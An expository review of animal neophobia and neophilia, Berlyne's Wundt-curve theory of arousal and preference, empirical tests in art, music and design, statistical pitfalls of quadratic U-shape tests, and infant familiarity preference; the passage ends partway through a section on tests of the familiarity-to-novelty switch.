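# Neophobia, the Wundt curve and the balance of curiosity against danger

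## Why new things both attract and frighten animals

Animals regularly come across new foods, objects and places. A rat that finds an unfamiliar grain may eat it, leave it alone, or nibble a little and wait. The grain could feed the rat for weeks or kill it overnight, and the rat often cannot tell which. Biologists call the avoidance of new things neophobia and the spontaneous attraction to them neophilia. The same animal can show both within a few minutes.

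A stimulus is novel to the degree that an animal has not met it before, or has not met it in that place. Hardly anything is new in every respect. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) argue in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* that animals never perceive a stimulus as completely new. The brain compares each one with past experience, so an animal that once fell ill from one food may balk at another that resembles it. Species also inherit some fears. Nobody has met a three-headed dragon, as Dorfman and colleagues point out, but a person who hesitated in front of one would be reacting to more than its newness. Similarly, an experimenter who uses a stuffed hawk as the "new object" cannot attribute an animal's hesitation to novelty alone.

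New things can attract animals strongly. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) reports that more than 100 species, from reptiles to monkeys, are known to prefer novelty. In *Exploration in the Rat and the Marmoset*, Forster recounts early experiments in which rats crossed an electrified grid to explore an unfamiliar space. She also describes Harlow's hand-reared monkeys, which had never had to search for food or water but still worked at puzzles for long periods. *Exploration and curiosity in birds* defines exploration, the wider term for such behaviour, as activity that takes time, satisfies no immediate need and serves to obtain information.

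Researchers usually measure neophobia as a latency, the time an animal takes to approach, touch or eat something. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, timed 22 captive tokay geckos in three tests. First, they held an insect in long forceps near the gecko's snout and timed the strike, comparing familiar crickets with less familiar prey. They then offered a familiar cricket next to a piece of egg carton or a cardboard tube and timed the strike again. Finally, they opened the lid of a box inside an empty glass tank and timed how long the gecko took to climb out. The geckos hesitated to attack the less familiar prey, to feed near the objects and to enter the new space.

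Latency is harder to interpret than to record. A hungry animal may hurry towards food that it fears, and Dorfman and colleagues suspect that this is why one study of wild rats found no neophobia. A slow response to one kind of novelty also does not imply a slow response to another. *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* reports that wariness of new spaces was not correlated with wariness of new objects in wild-caught house sparrows.

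### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that a rat finds a new food which will be available for 30 days. If the food is safe, it is worth 1 unit a day. If it is lethal, the first meal costs the rat 1,000 units, which stands for everything it would otherwise have gained from the rest of its life. Let *p* be the chance that the food is lethal. Eating pays on average only if

30 × (1 − *p*) > 1,000 × *p*,

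that is, if *p* is below 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. A rat that is 95% sure the food is safe should leave it alone.

The numbers are invented, but the two possible mistakes generally do unequal harm. Szabo and Ringler call failing to avoid a real threat a false negative, which can kill the animal, and avoiding something harmless a false positive, which makes it miss an opportunity. They think this difference explains why animals generally err on the side of caution.

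Death differs from other harms because it ends learning. If the bad outcome were an illness equal to a loss of 10 units, the rat could eat once, feel sick and never touch the food again, and the threshold would rise from 2.9% to 75%. The rat can also correct a mistaken refusal by trying the food the next day, with 29 days of food still to come. By waiting a day, it loses at most 1 unit, the same as the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, so waiting is worthwhile if the rat learns even a little in the meantime.

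This argument for caution weakens when the food lasts longer. If the food were available for a single day, the threshold would be about 0.1%. It is 2.9% here because the first meal also shows the rat whether it can eat safely on the other 29 days. A rat that never tries a safe food never learns that it is safe, and misses out for as long as the food is available. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, note that avoidance protects animals from danger but also keeps them from learning about new resources.

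### One scale or two drives

These disadvantages explain why an animal should be able both to approach and to avoid new things, but not how it does so. On one view, neophobia and neophilia are the two ends of a single scale. Halliday and Lester proposed a version of this in the 1960s, in which novelty arouses only fear. The animal approaches when the fear is low or moderate and withdraws when it is high. In other versions, the animal seeks a moderate level of arousal or of novelty itself. The inverted-U curve that Daniel Berlyne made famous is one example.

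Montgomery proposed the rival view in 1955 that new things evoke both curiosity and fear, each with its own strength, and that the animal's behaviour is the net result. Greenberg and Mettke-Hofmann applied the idea to ecology in 2001. According to *Inference by Exclusion in Goffin Cockatoos (Cacatua goffini)*, they expected exploration and neophilia to be highest in island species, which face fewer predators and use a wider range of foods.

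Both views allow for hesitant approach, as when a cat stretches towards a new box, jumps back and comes forward again. On the single-scale view, the animal is near the point where approach turns into withdrawal. Its fear rises as it gets close and falls as it backs off, and neither the tendency to approach nor the tendency to withdraw has to be strong at any time. On the two-drive view, the animal may badly want to inspect the object and be badly frightened of it at once, so its advances and retreats can both be vigorous.

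The predictions differ more clearly when an animal has no fear. On the Halliday–Lester view, mild fear drives exploration, so the animal should lose interest. On Montgomery's view, it should explore more, because fear no longer competes with its curiosity. If neophobia and neophilia are opposite ends of a single scale, a strongly neophobic animal must also be weakly neophilic, but if they are separate drives, individuals can have any combination of the two.

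Researchers need to measure attraction to new things (neophilia) and fear of them (neophobia) separately. *Neophilia in wolves and dogs* describes the usual method, in which neophobia tests put food near something new, while neophilia tests offer a new object without food, so that the animal has no reason to approach except the newness. In tests like these, the two tendencies often look separable. Budaev (1997), in *"Personality" in the Guppy*, found two dimensions in the responses of 29 guppies to novelty, one of activity and exploration and one of fear and avoidance. *Exploration and curiosity in birds* reports that neophobia, curiosity and the length and intensity of exploration are independent of one another in reed warblers and other species. *Seizing opportunities*, a 2025 paper on Goffin's cockatoos, adds that different selection pressures, and perhaps different genes, may produce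 attraction and aversion.

Russell reviewed the animal experiments in 1973 and found them largely compatible with the two-drive view. He thought some of the results offered as decisive support for Halliday and Lester were equivocal. However, Forster describes an experiment that gives them some support, in which Lester gradually changed part of a maze from a closed passage to an elevated one. The rats' tendency to approach it first rose and then fell, as a single scale of fear would predict. Forster also reports a general criticism of drives, that researchers infer a drive to explore from the exploring and then use the drive to explain it. The two-drive view avoids this circularity only where researchers can change one drive without changing the other.

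In *A Model of the Mechanisms Underlying Exploratory Behaviour*, Gabora and Colgan (1990) studied exploration in banded killifish, a small fish. They collected the fish from two lakes in Ontario, one with predators such as bass and pike and one without. Groups of five could swim from a holding chamber into a tank containing plastic bottles, a flowerpot and patterned wallpaper, and the experimenters counted how many grid lines the fish crossed each minute.

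| | Lake without predators | Lake with predators |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak activity | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Peak, lines crossed per minute | 51.7 | 45.3 |
| Total lines crossed in 20 minutes | 335 | 497 |
| Manner of movement | fairly steady, region by region | quick darts between long periods of stillness |

Gabora and Colgan explain the curves as a competition between a system that excites exploration and one that inhibits it. Both systems weaken as the fish explore and find neither food nor enemies. Inhibition also weakens with time, even when the fish don't explore. A predator is likely to come to a fish that stays still, so an uneventful wait is evidence of safety, but food rarely comes to the fish, so waiting is little evidence of whether there is any nearby. Exploration therefore starts late, climbs while inhibition drops faster than excitation, and fades once the tank is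 familiar. In a computer simulation, they reproduced all four differences between the two curves by changing only how fast inhibition faded with time.

Surprisingly, the fish that started more cautiously explored more in total. This fits the idea of separate drives for curiosity and fear, because slow exploration uses up curiosity slowly. But it could also fit a single scale, if these fish spent longer at the moderate level of fear that makes an animal explore. The experiment had only three groups from each lake, and the lakes may differ in more than their predators, so it illustrates Montgomery's view better than it tests it.

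*Dynamics of Approach-Avoidance Conflict during Exploration of Novel Objects in Mice* describes mice that moved back and forth near a new object in a circular track. At the same distance from the object, they behaved as if under a different force when approaching than when retreating. The simplest two-drive view cannot explain this, because it adds a pull from curiosity to a push from fear, each depending only on distance. A single scale of fear that depends only on position cannot explain it either. The mouse's recent movements must also matter somehow. Two separate tendencies still seem the better working assumption, mainly because of the evidence from individuals, but how they combine from moment to moment is unsettled.

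### New things, new places and closed doors

An object can be new in itself (stimulus novelty) or new in the place where the animal finds it (contextual novelty). Wallace and Barnett (1990), in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus*, separated the two using wild rats trapped in the roof of a university building. Each rat lived in a four-armed maze. Sixteen rats grew used to a small metal or glass object in each of two arms, and the experimenters then put a different kind of object in one of them every day. The rats entered that arm as promptly as before. Another eight rats grew used to empty arms. When objects first appeared there, most took longer to enter, and in some the delay lasted through all 12 days of testing. After entering, they returned as often and stayed as long as they had when the arms were empty.

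Wallace and Barnett offer two explanations. Perhaps adding an object where there had been nothing is a bigger change than swapping one object for another, and rats react when the change exceeds some threshold. Or perhaps rats avoid changes in where objects are, and pay little attention to changes in an object's features. Earlier experiments they cite seem to favour the second explanation, since moving a familiar object to another spot could also cause avoidance.

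Whether an animal prefers new things also depends on how familiar its surroundings are. In *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, Sheldon (1969) placed laboratory rats on an unfamiliar runway that led to two boxes, one with an object from their home cage and one with a new object. Her test statistics imply that 52 of 72 rats chose the familiar object on the first day. By the twelfth day, after a total of roughly eight minutes on the runway, 48 of the 72 chose the new one. She then put half the rats in a cage with strange objects, strange rats and a hamster for an hour, and these rats tended to go back to the familiar object.

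This seems to conflict with the finding Wallace and Barnett report, that wild rats avoid new objects only in places they know, but the experiments differ in several ways. Laboratory rats tolerate novelty far better than wild ones. Sheldon also offered a choice between two objects, while the wild-rat studies recorded whether an object delayed or deterred a visit. And a new object may not stand out in a place where everything is unfamiliar.

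Sheldon's rats also did not choose to be on the runway. Forced exposure is common in the laboratory. The best-known example is the open field test, in which the experimenter puts an animal in an unfamiliar open space with a wall around it. The review *The open field test* points out that the animal is reacting to being taken from home and transferred as well as to the space. It may run about because it is curious or because it is looking for a way out. Welker found in the 1950s that rats moved about a great deal when he confined them in a new place, but much less when they could retreat to a small dark box next to it. He concluded that the confined rats were trying to escape.

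In voluntary exposure, the animal starts somewhere familiar and can stay there, so entering the new place is better evidence of attraction. The killifish had this choice after spending a day in their holding chamber. The geckos had it only in part. They could stay in the box, but someone had caught them in it and carried it to the tank.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that neuroscientists also use to model how animals learn from reward. Its basic terms apply to any animal or program that learns by trial and error, and the example of choosing where to have lunch is enough to introduce them.

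The agent is the person choosing where to have lunch. Her state is her situation, such as being on the high street at noon with an hour to spare. Her actions are the things she can do there, such as going to her usual café or trying the new one next door. The reward is what she gets immediately, in this case her enjoyment of the meal on a scale from 0 to 10. The value of a state or an action is the total reward she can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Trying a new café can therefore have a high value even if the first lunch is likely to be mediocre, because if the café turns out to be good, she can enjoy many better lunches there.

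A prediction error is the difference between what an animal predicted and what occurred. If the animal expected a meal to rate 5 and it rated 8, the error is +3, and the animal might raise its estimate for next time to 6. A disappointing meal gives a negative error and lowers the estimate. An animal can learn this way only if it survives the meal, so it can't learn to avoid a lethal food by eating it.

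It also assumes that she goes in. If she expects a 4 from the new café and an 8 from her usual one, she may never try the new café, and then no error corrects the 4. Jaegle and colleagues describe programs that avoid this problem by treating novelty as a reward in itself, which adds value to the untried option.

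## Berlyne's theory of arousal and the tests of the Wundt curve

Animals often approach a little novelty and avoid a lot of it, and psychologists have tried to describe both reactions with a single curve. Wilhelm Wundt, the German founder of experimental psychology, drew it in 1874 to show how the pleasantness of a sensation changes with its strength. *Less is more*, a 2025 paper on vision and liking, notes that he meant simple stimuli such as light. A faint light gives little pleasure, a moderate one gives more, and a dazzling one is unpleasant, so the curve rises from about zero to a peak and then falls below zero.

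Nearly a century later, Daniel Berlyne put a much broader variable, arousal potential, on the horizontal axis. This is the power of a stimulus to make a person or animal more alert and excited. According to *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016), he thought some of this power came from physical properties such as loudness, and some from links with survival, as with the smell of food. He thought most of it came from what he called collative variables, such as novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict, which depend on comparison. A picture, for example, is novel only in comparison with what the viewer has seen before.

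Berlyne explained the shape of the curve with two systems in the brain, one for reward and one for aversion, and treated pleasure as the reward minus the aversion. The reward system responds to quite low arousal potential and soon reaches its maximum. The aversion system has a higher threshold, but once active it can outweigh the reward system.

Each system's response follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. With *x* for arousal potential and some invented values, the calculation is

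pleasure = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − 2))) − 2 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − 5))).

The first term is the reward, which has a maximum of 1 and reaches half of that at a potential of 2. The second is the aversion, which has a maximum of 2 and reaches half of that at 5. At a potential of 1, the reward is 0.27 and the aversion is 0.04, so pleasure is +0.23. At 3, they are 0.73 and 0.24, so pleasure is +0.49, which is about as high as it gets. At 7, the reward has almost stopped growing at 0.99, but the aversion has reached 1.76, so pleasure is −0.77.

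Now suppose that three individuals differ only in the midpoint of the aversion system.

| | Cautious (midpoint 4) | Average (midpoint 5) | Bold (midpoint 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure at potential 1 | +0.17 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Pleasure at potential 3 | +0.19 | +0.49 | +0.64 |
| Pleasure at potential 5 | −0.51 | −0.05 | +0.41 |
| Pleasure at potential 7 | −0.91 | −0.77 | −0.47 |
| Potential with most pleasure | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
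| Potential where pleasure turns negative | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

All three individuals enjoy something mildly new and dislike something extremely strange. They differ most at a potential of 5, which the bold individual enjoys and the cautious one finds very unpleasant. Halving the average individual's maximum reward would lower the point where pleasure turns negative to 3.7, just as a lower aversion threshold does. An animal that avoids moderately strange things may therefore be unusually fearful or just not very curious.

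The curve therefore falls between the two views of neophobia and neophilia. Observed behavior varies along a single scale from approach to avoidance, but it is produced by two systems, like Montgomery's two drives, whose strengths can differ between individuals. In Berlyne's theory both systems respond to the same quantity, so making an object stranger always increases the activity of both.

### Relief, excitement and the best level of arousal

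In his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*, Berlyne treated reward as relief from arousal. In this account, a strange object arouses an animal, the arousal is unpleasant, and the animal investigates because learning about the object calms it. If people seek out excitement, they do so for the relief that follows. By about 1970, Berlyne had come to think that a moderate rise in arousal is rewarding in itself, although relief from high arousal is rewarding too. The two-system formula belongs to this later account.

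In 1955 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that arousal itself has a best level, somewhere in the middle. In Hebb's view, an under-aroused animal looks for stimulation and an over-aroused one avoids it, so the same object can be welcome at one time and unwelcome at another. Hebb's curve has the animal's level of arousal on its horizontal axis, while Berlyne's later curve has the stimulus's power to arouse.

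Suppose a woman finds a crossword in a waiting room. On Berlyne's 1960 account, the unanswered clues bother her, and she enjoys solving them because they then stop bothering her. On his later account, being mildly puzzled can be pleasant even before she has solved anything. On Hebb's account, whether she enjoys the crossword depends on how she feels beforehand. She may welcome it after a dull hour but not if she is already nervous about seeing the doctor. In *A shared "optimal-level of arousal"*, Gustafsson, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Burdett (2024) propose updating this idea to allow for context and differences between people.

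All three accounts make the doubtful assumption that arousal is a single quantity. Marin and colleagues report that research on the nervous system has not supported Berlyne's concept of arousal. Other critics object that one quantity cannot explain the variety of emotions people feel in response to art. Most tests avoid the problem by comparing complexity or novelty directly with pleasure, so their results can support the curve without supporting Berlyne's explanation of it.

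### Repetition

Berlyne reported some of his experiments in a 1970 paper on novelty, complexity and hedonic value. He concluded from such work that people prefer medium complexity to either extreme.

The theory also predicts the effects of repetition, and *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* quotes Berlyne on this. A new and complex stimulus starts to the right of the peak, where it is unpleasant. Each repetition makes it less novel and moves it to the left, so it should become less unpleasant, then pleasant, and finally boring. A simple stimulus starts near the peak or to the left of it, so repetition should soon make it dull.

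The evidence that repetition shifts a piece of music to the left along the Wundt curve is poor. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, a 2017 study, tested whether repeated listening would raise liking for complex music and lower it for simple music, but liking rose for both. In an experiment described in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), hearing the same musical fragments repeatedly lowered liking overall, but listeners still preferred medium complexity. If repetition had simply shifted each fragment to the left, listeners should have come to like the most complex ones more.

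People also tend to like things more just because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Hargreaves (1984) treats this as part of a wider inverted U, in which liking rises with familiarity and then falls. That could explain why liking rises in one experiment and falls in another, but only if researchers can tell in advance which side of the peak the music is on.

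### Chairs, paintings and piano music

Hung and Chen (2012), in *Effects of Novelty and Its Dimensions on Aesthetic Preference in Product Design*, tested the curve on chairs. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because people judged novelty against different standards. A kitchen chair looks more ordinary to someone thinking of kitchen chairs than to someone thinking of sofas. They therefore asked 34 design students to sketch the first chair that came to mind, and 25 drew something similar, with four legs, a flat seat and a vertical back. They then collected 523 photographs of chairs, removed those that people might compare with a different standard, and cut the rest down to 88. Sixty students sorted these photographs into nine groups from typical to unique, and again from ugly to beautiful.

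A straight line relating novelty to beauty explained 1% of the variation in beauty, while an inverted U explained 18.3%. The chairs that the students found most beautiful were moderately novel. But moderately novel chairs could also be ugly, so novelty alone was a weak predictor of beauty.

Hung and Chen explain the curve without arousal. They suggest that people like both typicality and novelty, and that the two preferences multiply. If novelty is *n*, from 0 to 1, and typicality is 1 − *n*, their product is *n*(1 − *n*), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. This explanation has no term for aversion, but it produces an inverted U just as Berlyne's two systems do, so the ratings of the chairs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

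*Reassessing the curvature effect in tables and chairs* (2025) found that people liked designs less the more novel they were. Hung and Chen argue that results like this can occur when people are shown too narrow a range of novelty, so that only one side of the Wundt curve appears.

Marin and colleagues investigated another explanation for the disagreements, that researchers use different words for pleasure. They showed 206 women photographs, cartoons made from the same photographs, or paintings, for five seconds each. Each woman rated complexity, arousal and familiarity, and one of beauty, pleasantness or liking. In a second experiment, 77 women with little musical training did the same for 92 short excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music.

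For the photographs and cartoons, complexity had no clear relation to any of the three ratings once Marin and colleagues allowed for familiarity. The results for the paintings and music were more interesting. In the table, 0 means no relation and +1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Rating word | Paintings, relation to complexity | Piano music, relation to complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | rises (+0.26) | inverted U |
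| Pleasantness | no clear relation (−0.16) | falls (−0.26) |
| Liking | no relation (+0.02) | rises (+0.29) |

Only one of the 12 combinations of material and rating word in the two experiments gave an inverted U. The fitted curve for that combination showed beauty peaking at a complexity of about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it explained 11% of the variation between excerpts.

Each word had its own group of about 25 women, so the groups might have had different tastes in music, although their three sets of complexity ratings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.96. The wording of the questions may explain more, because the women who rated pleasantness were judging their own emotional experience, while those who rated beauty were judging the music. A listener can admire or like a stormy piece without finding the experience pleasant.

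These results support the half of Berlyne's theory that links complexity to arousal. More complex music was more arousing, with correlations above 0.85, and the same was true of paintings, though less strongly. Marin and colleagues add that studies that fail to find an inverted U usually still find this relation. The link between arousal and pleasure is much less certain. In the music experiment, more arousing pieces were less pleasant (−0.44) but better liked (+0.24), so anyone who predicts "pleasure" from arousal has to specify whether they mean pleasantness or liking.

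Music has also provided the best case for the curve. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research and judged 50 compatible with the inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. But they used a "segmented" version of the model, in which a study can count as compatible if it finds only rising or only falling preference, without a peak. The total is therefore good evidence that most results on music fit at least part of the curve, but weaker evidence that most show a peak.

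Chmiel and Schubert also looked for cases where the model fails, and note in *Emptying rooms* that a few studies of extreme music found ratings stayed near the minimum even after further listening. Berlyne's theory implies that familiarity should eventually make such music more pleasant. Perhaps that would take far more repetitions than anyone would tolerate, or perhaps some music is unpleasant to most people however often they hear it.

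A result from 2019 fits the theory better. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) reports that Gold and colleagues measured how surprising music was and how uncertain listeners were about what would come next. People enjoyed moderately surprising music when uncertainty was low and music with few surprises when it was high. One would expect this if uncertainty and surprise both add to arousal potential, because an uncertain listener is already near the peak and a surprise would take her past it.

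Some researchers reject the curve altogether. Hung and Chen list a 1990 paper by Martindale, Moore and Borkum, subtitled "Anomalous findings of Berlyne's psychobiological theory", among the experiments that failed to confirm it. The main rival explanation is prototypicality, the idea that people prefer good examples of a category to odd ones. On that view, someone dislikes a strange chair because it is a poor example of a chair, and its effect on her arousal hardly matters.

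### Average curves and individual tastes

Averaged ratings can form an inverted U even when no individual's ratings do. For example, if two people rate a simple, a medium and a complex picture 7, 6 and 2, and a third person rates them 2, 6 and 7, the averages are 5.3, 6.0 and 3.7. The medium picture has the highest average, although nobody rated it highest.

In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) had thirty people rate 144 grey patterns made of circles, hexagons, squares or triangles, first for liking and then for complexity. On average, liking followed an inverted U. But when a computer program grouped people with similar liking ratings, it found two groups. Twenty people liked the patterns less as complexity increased (a correlation of −0.79), and the other ten liked them more (+0.87). Both groups rated complexity very similarly, so they differed in taste rather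 than perception.

Güçlütürk and colleagues then compared a statistical model in which everybody shared the same inverted U with one in which each group had its own straight line. The second model fitted the data much better. The researchers concluded that the inverted U can be an artefact of averaging and that the "average observer" may not exist.

The experiment clearly shows that people differ, but it does not show that individual preferences are straight lines. The average of straight lines is always a straight line, never an inverted U. In the invented example, the average has a peak only because each person's ratings bend, changing little between two of the pictures and a lot between the others. The two groups' preferences must have bent in a similar way. The comparison also favoured the straight lines, because the program had formed the groups from the same ratings that were then used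 to test the models. The program was also limited to between two and eight groups, so it could not put everyone in a single group.

Defenders of Berlyne can reply that each person has an inverted U with the peak in a different place. In the earlier example, the cautious individual's pleasure peaks at a potential of 2.2 and the bold one's at 3.5. If an experimenter showed them pictures with potentials from 2.5 to 3.5, the cautious individual's pleasure would fall steadily and the bold one's would rise steadily. *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia*, a 2024 study of music that makes people want to move, gives this some support. People who were more sensitive to musical reward peaked at higher complexity. However, the correlation was only 0.2, and the researchers had largely assumed that there were peaks by fitting a curve of the same general form to everyone.

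This reply also makes the theory harder to refute, since any rise or fall might be part of an inverted U that the study did not fully sample. A fair test would show each person a range of stimuli wide enough to include both sides of the peak, and would set that range in advance, for example by measuring arousal separately.

### Why a fitted curve does not prove a U

Researchers who look for an inverted U usually fit a quadratic, an equation of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and check whether *c* is negative and statistically significant. An early post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports a check of about a dozen papers on U-shaped relations in economics and psychology. All of them used this method.

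A quadratic can bend in only one direction, so if the data rise quickly and then level off, the best-fitting quadratic may turn downwards even though the data never do. For example, *y* = log(*x*) keeps rising as *x* increases, but the quadratic that best fits its values at many evenly spaced points between 0 and 10 peaks at *x* = 8 and then falls. A researcher who trusted that quadratic would wrongly conclude that *y* declines at high values of *x*.

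Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, found that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can give this false result every time. In other conditions it can miss a real U however much data there is. He proposes fitting one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values. For an inverted U, the first line must rise and the second fall, and both slopes must be statistically significant. The lines do not have to meet, because each estimates only the average slope on its side.

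The method depends on where the data are split. Simonsohn's procedure, which he calls "Robin Hood", chooses a point that strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger. After he published the test, a reader found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the split than on the other. A standard correction for unequal noise solved the problem. When Simonsohn applied the test to published work, he found that the rise was strong in two psychology papers but the supposed fall was far from significant. Two U-shapes in another paper passed the test.

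Hung and Chen's study of chairs and Marin and colleagues' study of piano music both used quadratics, so the objection applies to both, but it is less serious for the chairs. A straight line explained only 1% of the variation in their beauty. If beauty had simply risen with novelty and then levelled off, the line should have picked up a clear upward trend, so the fall at high novelty is probably real. The evidence from piano music is weaker, because after allowing for familiarity, the quadratic term had a *p*-value of 0.037, not far below the usual limit of 0.05. A significant quadratic can be weak evidence for an inverted U. *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, a 2019 study, found that an inverted U fitted people's liking for melodies with a *p*-value of 0.033, but a straight line fitted almost equally well.

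### Recent tests, and other reasons for a peak

Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, measured preference mainly by how long listeners stayed with a sound, and compared the sounds directly instead of fitting a quadratic. They tested 12 budgerigars in an aviary with three perches. Landing on one perch started a rapid sequence of tones, landing on another started a different kind, and the third perch was silent. Thirty-two people did a similar test by standing on floor mats, and were told only to explore. The sequences repeated one pattern throughout, changed to a new pattern after every four repetitions, or were random.

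| Average length of a visit | Budgerigars | People |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated pattern (low complexity) | 93.7 seconds | 5.50 seconds |
| Changing patterns (medium) | 109.5 seconds | 6.28 seconds |
| Random tones (high) | 78.9 seconds | 6.12 seconds |
| Silence | 129.2 seconds | 5.86 seconds |

Of the three kinds of sound, both species stayed longest with the one of medium complexity. The birds stayed with it significantly longer than with either of the others. The people's average times were all within a second of one another, and they stayed with random tones almost as long as with changing patterns.

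The birds stayed longest with silence, which is hard to reconcile with Berlyne's theory because silence should have even less arousal potential than a repeated pattern, and so give less pleasure. But a bird may stay on a quiet perch to rest. A recording from the birds' home aviary was also playing softly throughout, so they could hear their companions best from the silent perch. Time on a perch therefore doesn't measure pleasure alone, and latency has the same limitation as a measure of fear.

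In *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images*, by Spehar and Wilde (2026), 89 students rated computer-made images that varied in the balance of fine and coarse detail. Preference rose as complexity fell from high to intermediate, then stayed about the same as the images became simpler. The results showed only the right-hand side of the inverted U, perhaps because even the simplest images were not simple enough to bore anyone.

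Even where there is a peak, Berlyne's aversion system may not be the cause. *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model* (2026) relates the peak to learning. In its experiments, people tried out design options whose results revealed varying amounts about similar options. Trying an option teaches little if its result reveals nothing about the others, and further trials are pointless if it reveals nearly everything. People enjoyed and valued trying options most between these extremes. *Less is more* suggests instead that the peak comes from balancing the benefits of stimulation against the energy the visual system uses. Neither explanation requires the viewer to find anything threatening.

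### Dislike and fear

Berlyne's theory attributes both dislike of an odd picture and fear of a strange object to the aversion system. Ratings of art can therefore be used as evidence about neophobia, but the two situations have little in common. Someone rating a photograph of a chair is in no danger and does not have to go near the chair. Hung and Chen's students gave low marks for beauty to a chair that resembled a high-heeled shoe, but presumably none of them was afraid of it. A rat with an unfamiliar grain has to allow for the chance that it is lethal. Two grains can be equally new and equally arousing but differ in how much harm they could do.

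Spehar and Wilde's results suggest that even discomfort and dislike are not quite the same. As the images became simpler, discomfort kept falling after preference levelled off. If people disliked images only because they were uncomfortable to look at, preference should have kept rising. Visual discomfort is closer to a reason for turning away, though it is not fear either.

Spehar and Wilde also describe an experiment by Burtan and colleagues that measured how fast people walked towards large projected patterns. Afterwards, one group rated how much they liked each pattern and another rated how uncomfortable it was. People walked fastest towards patterns of intermediate complexity. Their speed was related to discomfort, in combination with complexity, but not to liking. Ratings of liking can therefore miss something that affects how people approach even harmless pictures.

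The separation also holds in the other direction, since the listeners in Marin and colleagues' experiment liked arousing music that others found unpleasant. If people have an aversion system of the kind Berlyne proposed, they can still seek out experiences that it should make them avoid.

A direct test would measure how the same people react to complex patterns and to strange objects. If one aversion system controls both reactions, people who dislike complex patterns should also be slow to touch a strange object. Making them feel safer should lead them to approach the object sooner and to prefer more complex patterns. If fear depends mainly on possible harm, reassurance should shorten the delay but have little effect on which patterns they prefer.

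## When infants and adults prefer the familiar

The Wundt curve can explain why people dislike extremely strange things. But infants and adults also sometimes prefer a familiar picture to a new one when both are ordinary and harmless. Much of the research on this preference is about infants, who have seen little, so an experimenter can largely control how familiar a picture becomes.

Infants can't rate pictures or follow instructions, so researchers time how long they look at each picture. The experimenter first shows the infant one picture (familiarisation), either for a fixed time or until the infant has looked at it for a set total time, and then shows the same picture next to a new one. If the infant looks at the new picture for 6 of the next 10 seconds, its novelty preference is 60%. Anything below 50% is a familiarity preference. In a related method, the experimenter repeats one picture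 until the infant looks at it much less (habituation), and then tests whether the infant looks longer at a new one.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that longer looking could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that researchers can rarely tell these apart in infant experiments. An infant may also look at a new picture only because it is tired of the old one. A familiarity preference in these tests is also not the same as neophobia, because the infant usually sits on a parent's lap, where it probably feels safe, and doesn't have to approach anything. An infant that stares at the old picture may just still be taking it in.

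### The Hunter and Ames model

Hunter and Ames turned this last idea into a model in 1988. They proposed that where infants look depends on how much they have learned. Before familiarisation, both pictures are new and the infant has no preference. As it starts to encode one picture, or form a memory of it, it looks longer at that picture because there is still more to learn about it. Once encoding is nearly complete, there is little left to learn about the old picture and the infant prefers a new one. As its preference shifts from the old picture to the new one, it reaches a point where it looks at both equally.

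The switch comes later if the picture is harder to encode and sooner if the infant is older. For example, suppose a baby needs to look at a plain cross for 10 seconds to encode it fully, and at a detailed pattern for 40 seconds. If its preference switches when it has encoded half of the picture, it will switch sooner for the cross. These numbers are invented, and the model has no formula for when the switch occurs.

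| Time spent looking | Cross encoded | Preference after the cross | Pattern encoded | Preference after the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0% | none | 0% | none |
| 4 seconds | 40% | familiar | 10% | familiar |
| 5 seconds | 50% | none | 12.5% | familiar |
| 10 seconds | 100% | new | 25% | familiar |
| 20 seconds | 100% | new | 50% | none |
| 40 seconds | 100% | new | 100% | new |

After 10 seconds with each picture, the same baby prefers something new to the cross but still prefers the pattern to something new. An older baby who encodes twice as fast would start to prefer something new after 2.5 seconds with the cross and 10 seconds with the pattern. After 15 seconds with the pattern, the younger baby would still prefer it, while the older one would prefer a new picture.

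Sheldon's rats made a similar switch, but they did so because their surroundings had become familiar. They knew the old object well from the start, whereas in the Hunter and Ames model the switch depends on how well the infant knows the object.

### Tests of the switch

*Effects of attention on infants' preference for briefly exposed visual stimuli* (1997) reports the predicted switch in infants aged 3 to 6 months. They preferred the familiar picture after seeing it for 2.5 or 5 seconds, and the new one after 10 or 20 seconds. Hunter, Ames and Koopman (1983) found the same switch in 8- and 12-month-olds playing with toys. There is also some evidence that difficulty matters. Seven-month-olds prefer new objects when the objects are visible but familiar ones when they are hidden, whereas 11-month-olds prefer new objects in both cases.

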